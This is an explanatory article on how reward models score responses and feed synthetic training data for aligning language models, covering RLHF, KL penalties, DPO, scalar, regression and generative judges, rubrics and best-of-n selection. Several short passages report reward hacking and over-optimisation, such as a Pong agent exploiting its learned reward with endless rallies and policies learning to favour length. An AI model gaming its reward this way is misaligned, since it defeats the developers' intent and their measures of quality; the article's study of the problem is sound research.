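# Reward models in synthetic-data pipelines for aligning large language models

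## What a reward model is for in preference-based alignment

A reward model is a neural network that scores or ranks one or more responses to a prompt, estimating how a human judge would rate them. Developers use reward models to align large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Aligning a model means training it to respond as its users and developers intend. After its initial training on web text, a language model only continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Further training teaches it first to answer questions and then to answer them well.

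Much of that further training now uses synthetic data, meaning text written by a model rather than a person. A language model can write far more responses than any team of people could read, so developers score them with a reward model. They then use the scores to choose which responses go into training and what role each one plays.

### Why alignment uses comparisons

People can teach a model to give good answers by writing examples for it to imitate. This works up to a point, but writing the examples is slow and takes skill. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out another problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*: training by imitation doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms.

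A formula for quality works little better. Summarisation researchers had long relied on ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of a machine's summary overlaps with that of a human one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their own, better models.

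Comparing two finished answers is much easier for a person than writing a good one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Unlike a question about who the president is, this one has no answer key. A reader can still pick a poem without being able to write a better one or define what makes a poem good.

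In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note that judging a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, though evaluation is again easier if the user also wants an explanation. The assumption looks weakest where a judge cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one, since a reward model trained on such judgements will reproduce the judge's mistakes.

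Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robots, a network trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict scores, but on Atari games neither had a consistent advantage. The case for asking people for comparisons instead of scores therefore rests more on what people find easy than on comparisons being generally better for training.

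### The three-stage recipe

The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and game-playing agents rather than language models. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the behaviour that looked better. A network learned to predict those choices, and the robot or agent trained to maximise the network's predictions. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a ready formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

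The learned network made it affordable to train agents from human feedback. Such an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone can watch. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and used the network to supply the reward for the rest. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in human labour and $25 in computing.

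In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from trial and reward, the system being trained is called a policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions of every kind. The three-stage recipe used to train the paper's model, InstructGPT, became the standard for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used nearly the same methods for the first ChatGPT.

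1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Contractors wrote good responses, and the pretrained model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward modelling.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four yields six preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, where a preference pair is a prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model started as a copy of the SFT model with a new output that gives a single number. It then trained, under a loss named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, to score the chosen response above the rejected one.
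3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, which carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

Human judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. Comparing InstructGPT with a model that had only the first stage of training is a fairer test of the second and third stages, and judges preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That gain comes from the human comparisons and the reinforcement learning together, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

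Stage two trains the reward model on noisy data. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those of contractors left out of the training 69.6% of the time. The reward models therefore came close to the level of agreement between contractors, but that level was itself fairly low. The data also came from only about 40 contractors following OpenAI's instructions, and the paper claims alignment to their preferences, not to human values in general.

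By 2026 the recipe has become one part of a longer process. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a verifier, which is a program or answer key that checks whether a response is correct. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiers as the main area of innovation. Developers still train on preferences for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and tact.

### KL divergence, the brake on training

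Without a constraint, stage three would push the policy towards whatever outputs score highest, however odd. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the SFT model. The SFT model stays fixed and is called the reference model in this role.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each response the policy might write has one probability under the policy and another under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, with each response weighted by how often the policy writes it. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

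Suppose that only two responses, A and B, are possible, and the reference model writes each half the time. Training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B. The KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

Now suppose the reference model writes A 99% of the time and B 1%, and training brings the policy to an even split. The sum becomes

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats.

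The probabilities have moved by similar amounts (40 points in one case, 49 in the other), yet the divergence is more than four times as large. KL divergence grows quickly when the policy often produces responses that the reference model almost never produced. The reward model has also had the least training on those responses, because most of its comparisons came from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant both to keep the policy away from such responses and to stop it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

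The full objective is then

average score − β × KL divergence,

where β is a number that developers choose. A large β holds the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it chase the score. The best policy under this objective has a known form: multiply each response's probability under the reference model by exp(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If A and B start at even odds and A scores one point higher, β = 1 gives a policy that writes A 73% of the time. With β = 0.25 the figure is 98%.

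### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning with a reward model is laborious because it keeps several large networks running at once and samples new responses throughout training. A reliable reward model is also hard to train, and a poor one can do great damage to the policy (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids both reinforcement learning and a separate reward model by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy.

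Scores determine the best policy, so any policy implies the scores for which it would be best. The implied score of a response is β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the difference between their scores. In the example with β = 1, the implied scores without that term are ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for A and ln(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for B. They differ by one point, the same margin that produced the policy.

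Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, using these implied scores in place of a separate reward model's. Training raises the implied score of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. DPO also keeps the KL constraint, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes is built into the loss through the reference model. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

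DPO still requires a label showing which response in each pair is the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues took these labels from existing preference data. A developer who generates millions of new responses has no human labels for them, but a reward model can supply them. The reward model, which DPO removes from the training step, is then used one step earlier to create the data.

### The synthetic-data loop

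In each round of the loop, developers sample several responses to each prompt, score them, select among them, and train the policy on the selection. They can then start another round with the improved policy.

For example, given the prompt "Write a short note asking my neighbour to keep the noise down after eleven", the policy writes four candidates in the sampling step. In practice developers draw more, often 10 to 30. The reward model then gives each candidate a score. The scores here are invented.

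| Candidate response | Score |
|---|---|
| A: four friendly sentences that name the hour and the problem | 1.8 |
| B: the same request at three times the length, with a bulleted list of suggestions | 2.1 |
| C: a curt demand that mentions the police | −0.4 |
| D: a polite note about parking | −1.5 |

A developer who wants only decent examples can use the reward model as a filter by setting a score threshold, say zero, and discarding C and D. The reward model acts as a ranker when the order matters. B comes first and can serve as a model answer for another round of SFT, or B and C can form a preference pair for DPO, with B as the chosen response and C as the rejected one. B scores 2.5 points higher than C but only 0.3 higher than A, and some training methods push the policy to separate two responses more strongly when the margin between them is wider. Reinforcement learning uses the score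 directly to update the policy, without building a separate dataset first. In margin-based training and reinforcement learning, the reward model is a source of the training signal itself.

In the last step, the policy trains on the data kept during selection. After that, when a user asks for a short note, the policy is more likely to write a response like B and less likely to write one like C.

This is mostly an improvement, because the threats and the note about parking are gone and no person had to read them. But the user asked for a short note, so A was probably the better answer. A reward model that slightly overrates length would produce this table, and the policy would learn to write longer notes.

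### The difficulty with selecting on a learned score

Each score combines a candidate's true quality with the reward model's error, so picking the highest score favours both high quality and upward error. Suppose that among the candidates for a prompt, quality and error vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring of four candidates will then score about 1.46 points above the average, and only half of that lead, 0.73 points, comes from quality. With sixteen candidates the lead grows to about 2.5 points, half of it still error.

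In this simple case, selection still helps, since the chosen response really is better than the average one. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a policy can learn the pattern. Christiano and colleagues saw this in a test on the video game Pong, where a program that knew the game's true score stood in for the human judge and supplied comparisons only at the start of training. The learned reward captured part of the aim, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endlessly repeating rallies. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same problem with text. Light training against the reward model improved their summaries, but heavy training made them worse, even according to the judges whose choices the model had learned. This effect is known as over-optimisation.

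The remedy in Pong was to keep collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. A synthetic-data loop does not do this by itself. The same reward model scores the new responses, and it will overrate in the second round whatever it overrated in the first, unless someone collects fresh judgements and retrains it.

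## How a reward model turns a response into a score

Nearly all reward models, including InstructGPT's, are language models modified to output a score or a verdict instead of a continuation. The choice of output affects how much compute each judgement takes and determines whether scores for different prompts can be compared.

### One number from a linear head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers called the hidden state for each token. In the model described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), each hidden state holds 18,432 numbers, and the last layer converts them into a probability for each of the 256,000 tokens that could come next.

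To make a scalar reward model, developers replace a language model's last layer with a linear head. The head multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a single number, the score. It uses the hidden state at the end of the response because a language model processes text from left to right, so only the last position draws on the whole prompt and response. Scoring a response therefore takes one pass through the network, without generating any text.

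The head learns from preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

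loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the chosen response scores 2.1 and the rejected one 0.9, the score margin is 1.2, the probability is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Training adjusts the model to widen the margin, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the probability. This is 0.23 for the correctly ranked pair and 0.77 for the reversed pair, so pairs the model ranks incorrectly have more influence on training.

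This loss uses only the direction of a preference, so a slightly better response counts the same as a far better one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also recorded the strength of each preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and compared two ways of using it. The first subtracts the strength from the margin before applying the sigmoid, so the chosen response needs a bigger lead before the loss becomes small. The second multiplies the whole loss by the strength. For the pair above, a strength of 3 raises the loss from 0.26 to 1.95 by subtraction and to 0.79 by multiplication.

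Multiplication raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, while subtraction made no difference. Meta used subtraction for its Llama 2 models. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the subtracted term for Llama 3 after seeing the benefit shrink at larger scale.

Rankings of more than two responses need a further adjustment. All the pairs from one ranking share a prompt, and a reward model overfits if they are scattered through its training data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaged their losses, which also kept prompts with many ranked responses from outweighing prompts with few.

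### Why the score has no fixed zero

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 7.1 and 5.9. The margin is still 1.2, so the probability and the loss stay the same. More generally, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2* that shifting every score by any amount that depends only on the prompt produces an equally good Bradley–Terry model.

This is a problem when filtering responses with a single cut-off, as in the earlier example that dropped responses scoring below zero. Suppose two prompts, P and Q, each have one response scoring 2.1 and another scoring 0.9. A cut-off of 1.5 keeps one response for each prompt. A second reward model that scores every response to P five points lower and every response to Q five points higher has the same training loss, but the same cut-off now discards both responses to P and keeps both responses to Q.

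Real offsets are probably less extreme than this, since one network scores all the prompts, but the loss doesn't constrain them. The best Bradley–Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores between −33.50 and 2.65 on the RewardBench responses, and no score in that range marks the threshold for an acceptable answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore recommends such models only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to the same prompt.

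Comparing responses to different prompts would determine the offsets. If a judge prefers an answer to Q over an answer to P, shifting every score for Q changes the loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this on two public datasets, using an existing reward model in place of the true judge. Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, and they helped most where the responses to a prompt were very similar. The simulated judge could compare any two responses by their scores, but people may find it much harder to say whether a decent poem is better than a decent proof.

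When responses are either right or wrong, developers can train a reward model without pairs of responses. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from single responses labelled correct or incorrect and estimate, at each token, the probability that the final answer is correct. Process reward models similarly score each step of a worked solution, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. A probability has a natural scale. If answers that score 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, then 0.8 means the same for every problem and a single cut-off makes sense. Responses such as condolence letters can't be labelled correct or incorrect, so a fixed scale for them has to come from another source.

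### Ratings on several attributes

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the reward model that NVIDIA released with Nemotron-4 340B, takes its scale from human ratings. Its head produces five numbers instead of one, and each predicts how a person would rate the response on a scale from 0 to 4. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* model card defines the attributes:

- **Helpfulness:** how helpful the response is overall.
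- **Correctness:** whether it includes all the relevant facts, without errors.
- **Coherence:** whether it is consistent and clear.
- **Complexity:** how much expertise someone would need to write it.
- **Verbosity:** how much detail it gives relative to what the prompt asked for.

This kind of training is called regression, and it doesn't require comparing two responses. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and human ratings, so predicting 2.4 for a response that people rated 3 gives a loss of 0.36.

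The model card recommends combining the ratings into a single score with a weighted sum, using weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Suppose the model rates the two polite notes to a noisy neighbour from the earlier example, one three times as long as the other, at 3.4 for helpfulness, 3.5 for correctness, 3.8 for coherence and 1.0 for complexity, but rates the short note at 1.2 for verbosity and the long one at 3.0. The short note then scores 5.43 and the long one 4.84.

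Developers choose these weights partly as a matter of taste. For a smaller reward model built on Llama 3 70B, *HelpSteer2* used only helpfulness, correctness and coherence, with the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench. Those weights suit the benchmark but may not suit another developer's prompts. The attributes also overlap. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 in the HelpSteer2 ratings.

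NVIDIA prefers this design to pairwise ranking because, it says, regression is better at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length, and at capturing small differences between similar responses. According to the *HelpSteer2* paper, longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a model that learns only from binary choices may come to treat length as quality, whereas a model that also has to predict verbosity can learn to distinguish the two. The paper also says that a rating carries more information than a binary choice and allows comparison across prompts.

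The same NVIDIA group later compared regression with Bradley–Terry training. Earlier comparisons had been unfair because the two methods need different kinds of label, so for *HelpSteer2-Preference* annotators gave both kinds for the same prompts and responses. With the same 70-billion-parameter base model, the best regression model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7%. The test has only 2,985 pairs, too few for a 0.3-point gap to show which method is better. The 93.0% came from a model that predicted only helpfulness. The version that predicted all five attributes scored 92.4%, so the extra attributes did not improve overall accuracy.

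Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much length and style affect a reward model's scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports results on a test that varies the style of the responses and, in its hardest condition, gives the worse response the more impressive presentation. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a regression model, fell from 81.0% in the easiest condition to 56.1% in the hardest. The Bradley–Terry model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* fell further, from 92.2% to 47.8%. This difference favours regression, but the two models also differ in size and training data. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, fell only from 97.0% to 86.5%, so better data can apparently make a model less sensitive to style without the use of ratings.

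Regression has a clearer advantage in making scores comparable across prompts. Its predictions usually stay between 0 and 4, and the rating guidelines define 4 as perfectly helpful, 3 as mostly helpful and 0 as not helpful. A developer can therefore keep every response that scores above a fixed cutoff, such as 3. However, staying within the range is only weak evidence that a 3 means the same for a recipe as for a tax question.

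When NVIDIA scored another model's responses, the average helpfulness score was lower for real users' prompts than for machine-written ones, which NVIDIA took to mean that the real prompts were harder. If so, even a perfectly calibrated fixed cut-off would discard more of the responses to hard prompts, which may be the ones a developer most wants to keep.

Developers can combine ratings and comparisons. When two responses in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale misses. A Bradley–Terry model that started from the helpfulness-only regression model reached 93.7%, better than either method alone. However, the combined model no longer has the fixed scale, and a version of it produced the scores that ran from −33.50 to 2.65.

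### Verdicts in words

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes its judgment as text. The simplest version, LLM-as-judge, requires no training. A developer shows a general language model the prompt and two responses and asks which is better. Lambert prints a widely used set of instructions that tells the judge to be impartial, ignore the order and length of the responses, explain its assessment briefly, and then answer A, B or tie. Developers can also train a model to judge responses, as NVIDIA did for its later Nemotron 3 family.

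A judge model can give its verdict immediately or after writing out its reasoning, and the evidence on which is better depends on how the model learned to reason. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators explained in writing why they preferred one response, and the researchers trained some judges to produce such explanations before the verdict. These judges scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while judges trained to output only the verdict scored 90.0%. Both scored below the scalar models trained on the same comparisons. The researchers warn that they had only about 6,600 examples and that the explanations were free-form.

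Models that learned to reason by other means give different results. Liu and colleagues report that on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini chose the better response 74.8% of the time at low effort and 86.2% at high effort. Since the model was the same, the gain probably comes from the extra reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* reached 80.0% overall. It did better than o3-mini on knowledge questions (76.6% against 67.5%), where reasoning cannot supply a fact the judge never learned, and worse on coding (78.6% against 100%), where working through a program step by step can expose a bug.

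When a judge sees two responses at once, their order can change the verdict, a problem that scalar models avoid. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites position effects of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. Its own human annotators favoured the second response by about 5 percentage points, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Developers can randomise the order, which spreads the bias evenly, or ask for a verdict in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements.

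A pairwise verdict gives only a ranking. A developer can instead ask the judge to grade one response at a time, say out of ten, but the grades are absolute scores only if the judge applies the same standard every time. Liu and colleagues noted that grading single responses had worked better in other research, but they used comparisons because they could not hold people and language models to a shared standard.

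### Rubrics

Rubric-based reward models judge a response against a rubric, an explicit list of criteria set beforehand, so a developer can see what each verdict is based on. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and a second to apply it.

The training rubrics come from existing preference data. A language model receives a prompt with better and worse responses and writes criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a word limit, and others are broader principles, such as staying focused. The same model then judges the responses using the rubric, and the researchers keep only the rubrics that lead it to the original preference. Once trained, the rubric writer needs only the prompt to produce a rubric.

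In one example, the prompt asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two reasoning judges chose a response that broke the limit because they found it more detailed or vivid. The rubric-based judge, whose rubric listed the limit as a hard rule, chose the response that kept to it. The finished system, trained from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, averaged 70.1 across a set of benchmarks. Without that training, the same base model averaged 57.7 when it was only prompted to write a rubric and then judge.

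The authors acknowledge that the filter keeps rubrics that agree with the existing labels, so a bias in the labels can become a criterion. The verdict is also still a choice between two responses, and they describe absolute scoring as an open problem.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) have a language model score each response on separate criteria, then combine those scores in a weighted sum. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to derive 329 criteria from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document on how the models should behave. Each criterion covers one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it, so harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate criteria instead of opposite ends of one scale. The experiments used 89 of the criteria, partly because many of the others rarely applied and partly to reduce the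 amount of grading.

The researchers had a language model rank candidate responses, then fitted the initial weights to best predict its rankings. By hand, they then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument. Training a model on the responses that now scored highest made its answers more conservative, even on topics left out of training. A scalar reward model has no such weight to change, so a developer would usually have to collect new preferences instead.

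Some behaviours, such as flattery, can't be identified from a single response, because agreement with a user may also be honest. To detect them, the grader compares the response with new responses to an altered prompt, such as one without the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance changes. This is more informative than reading the response alone, but it requires generating extra text for each judgement.

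Each response gets a total score, but these totals may not be comparable across prompts. The weights come from rankings, and responses to some prompts could score higher because more of the rewarded criteria apply. Gaebler and colleagues used the score only to pick the best candidate for each prompt, so their results do not show whether a single cut-off would work across prompts.

### What a judgement costs

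According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, producing a scalar or regression score takes about as much compute as generating one token, while a judge that writes an explanation may need to generate hundreds. The table compares this compute with what each design returns.

| Design | Goes in | Comes out | Work per judgement | Usable across prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | Prompt, one response | One number | One pass | No, ranks responses to the same prompt |
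| Five-attribute regression | Prompt, one response | Five ratings and a weighted sum | One pass | Yes, by design |
| Generative judge | Prompt, usually two responses | Verdict, with or without reasoning | From about one token to hundreds or more | Only if it grades single responses to a steady standard |
| OpenRubrics | Prompt, two responses | Rubric and verdict | A reusable rubric, then a short judgement | No |
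| Constitution rubric | Prompt, one response | Up to 89 item scores and a weighted sum | Up to 89 gradings, some needing new responses | Untested |

*OpenRubrics* includes timings for 100 samples. The paper's own system took 131 seconds, and reasoning judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters mostly took between 171 and 382 seconds. One 7-billion-parameter judge took 26 seconds but was much less accurate. A rubric depends only on the prompt, so a developer comparing many responses to the same prompt can write the rubric once and store it.

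A pairwise judge that compares every pair also makes more judgements than a scalar model. Ten candidates require 10 scores or 45 comparisons, and 30 candidates require 30 scores or 435 comparisons. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, cite this quadratic growth as a reason labelling with language models is expensive. A developer who needs only the best response can compare each winner with the next candidate, which takes nine comparisons for ten candidates, but an early mistake may eliminate the best response.

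Even one pass can require a lot of hardware. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters, needs 16 of NVIDIA's H100 processors to run at standard precision. The largest Skywork-Reward-V2 models have only 8 billion parameters.

### Ten thousand ratings or 26 million pairs

Changing the data has improved accuracy more than changing the loss. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base, and every version with a modified loss scored lower on average than the version with the original loss. They caution that this comparison covers only one family of models. Changing the data made a difference of more than 20 points in one of NVIDIA's experiments.

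The HelpSteer2 dataset has 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each. Nearly all the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. At least three of about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated each response, and two more joined when the first three disagreed strongly. NVIDIA measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the company clarified its guidelines, added checks and removed unreliable annotators, and then to 0.79 after it discarded the samples that annotators still disputed.

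That last rise in agreement comes from leaving out hard cases, not from people agreeing more. The final dataset excludes about half of the annotations. A reward model built from this dataset is trained on few responses about which careful people differ, so its scores for such responses deserve less trust.

The selection still helped on RewardBench. NVIDIA trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on four datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for Open Assistant, 73.9% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. HH-RLHF is roughly ten times the size of HelpSteer2.

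*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows that more data can also help once the labels have been checked. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People checked some of the labels using search engines and language models, but made the final decisions themselves. Language models labelled other pairs, which were used to train a reward model. The researchers tested this model on the human-checked pairs, looked for unchecked pairs similar to those it got wrong, and had language models label them, with human-checked examples in the prompt. The second stage, which involved no people, kept pairs whose labels matched the reward model's preferences and sent the rest to language models to be relabelled. Another model, trained only on human-checked pairs, served as an additional filter.

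In tests on an early collection of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model. With checked pairs, accuracy kept rising as the data grew. Putting discarded pairs back with their labels reversed helped further, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the collection, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

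Liu and colleagues also tested which part of the checking mattered, though only for the first of the eight rounds. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The researchers suggest that their language-model judges may have been too weak.

A separate test varied what the human annotators had to work with. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by only 0.4 points, less than the difference of up to 0.6 points between batches of data. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and to 3.2 points when they had search engines, language models and a full set of rules as well. Most of the gain came once annotators could look up facts and run code.

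## How scores become training data

Once a reward model has scored a batch of responses, a developer needs a rule for turning the scores into training examples. Different rules make very different datasets from the same scores. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 1.9, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −2.0, for a mean of 0.5. The first response is clearly ahead, the next six are fairly close together, and the last is far behind, perhaps because it breaks off halfway through.

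### Filtering with a threshold

The simplest rule is a score threshold. A threshold of 1.0 keeps the responses that scored 1.9, 1.2 and 1.0. All three go into the SFT data with equal weight, so the policy learns to imitate the third-best response as closely as the best.

NVIDIA used a score threshold to filter the synthetic dialogues for Nemotron-4 340B. A language model wrote both sides of each three-turn dialogue, playing both the assistant and a user with a specified personality. NVIDIA removed polite phrases such as "Thank you for" from the user's turns to make them more like real questions, then dropped every dialogue that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored below a preset level. The language model always chose the most probable next token, which produces the same text every time, so there were no alternative responses to rank, but a threshold needs only one response.

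Some ways of selecting training data need scores that mean the same for every prompt. NVIDIA designed its regression model to produce such scores. Bradley–Terry training, which uses comparisons between responses, doesn't guarantee them, but the resulting scores can still be usable in practice. Meta trained the reward models for *Llama 2* (2023) on comparisons, then had three annotators rate single responses on a seven-point scale, and found that the scores tracked the ratings well.

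Meta's safety reward model gave each response a score between 0 and 1, and Meta flagged those below 0.15 as potentially unsafe. On the test set, 89% of the flagged responses were unsafe, but this cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. A higher cut-off would catch more of them but also flag more safe ones. Meta used the cut-off during reinforcement learning to decide when safety should override helpfulness, but a developer filtering a dataset faces the same trade-off.

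### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt, whatever its score. If the best of eight responses scores 1.9, best-of-8 keeps only that one. A hard prompt whose best response scores 0.3 still contributes an example, whereas a threshold of 1.0 would leave that prompt out of the data.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) builds a training loop on this rule. In each round, the policy trains on the best of K responses to each prompt, and the rounds continue until the reward stops rising. Developers already used best-of-n to answer users directly, but that requires generating n responses to every question. Training on the best responses moves the extra generation into training, so the finished model needs to answer only once.

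Sampling, scoring and training happen separately in RAFT, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. PPO usually needs four at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which predicts the reward. RAFT's selected responses also form a dataset that people can read before training, which Dong and colleagues see as a way to catch reward hacking. RAFT uses only the order of the scores within a prompt, so it doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero.

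Ranking by reward alone doesn't account for how far the policy has drifted from the original model, so RAFT has an optional KL penalty that is subtracted from each score before ranking. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the initial one. Suppose earlier rounds have made the 1.9 response 55 times as likely as it was at the start and left the probability of the 1.2 response unchanged. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so with β = 0.2 the first response's penalty is 0.8 and its score drops to 1.1. The second response has no penalty, so it now ranks first with 1.2.

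Meta used best-of-n, which it called rejection sampling, to train Llama 2. For each prompt, the newest model generated K answers, and the best reward model available at the time selected one for fine-tuning. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers. The smaller Llama 2 models were trained on its selected answers, so their data was off-policy, meaning it came from a model other than the one being trained. Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth of five successive versions, and after that it also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model.

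Meta estimated how much extra samples could help by comparing the highest and median scores among up to 100 responses per prompt. The highest score kept rising with the number of responses while the median stayed flat, and Meta interpreted the gap between them as the potential gain from training on the best response. For the eight candidates, the median is 0.7 and the gap is 1.2 points. However, this is a gain in the reward model's score, and part of any top response's lead comes from error in the reward model. A larger n also moves the policy further from the reference model.

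More samples help only if they differ. Developers control this variety with the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. For a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 responses was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best temperature shifted during training, so Meta recommends readjusting it as training continues.

The loop also had a failure that average scores did not reveal. Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, and it was worse at writing rhyming lines in poems even though the models were improving overall. Meta then added the top responses from all earlier versions to the pool. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. Keeping the earlier responses takes little effort, so the practice seems sensible even with limited evidence.

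*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes much the same procedure, with K usually between 10 and 30. The prompts came from Meta's human annotation work. The best checkpoint from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill, generated the responses, and the reward model selected among them. Meta more than doubled the speed of sampling with PagedAttention, a memory-management technique. After SFT on the selected responses, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO instead of PPO.

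### Building preference pairs

Best-of-8 discards seven responses, so the policy gets no examples of what to avoid. DPO can also learn from bad responses because it trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, usually the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Here, those scores are 1.9 and −2.0, a margin of 3.9.

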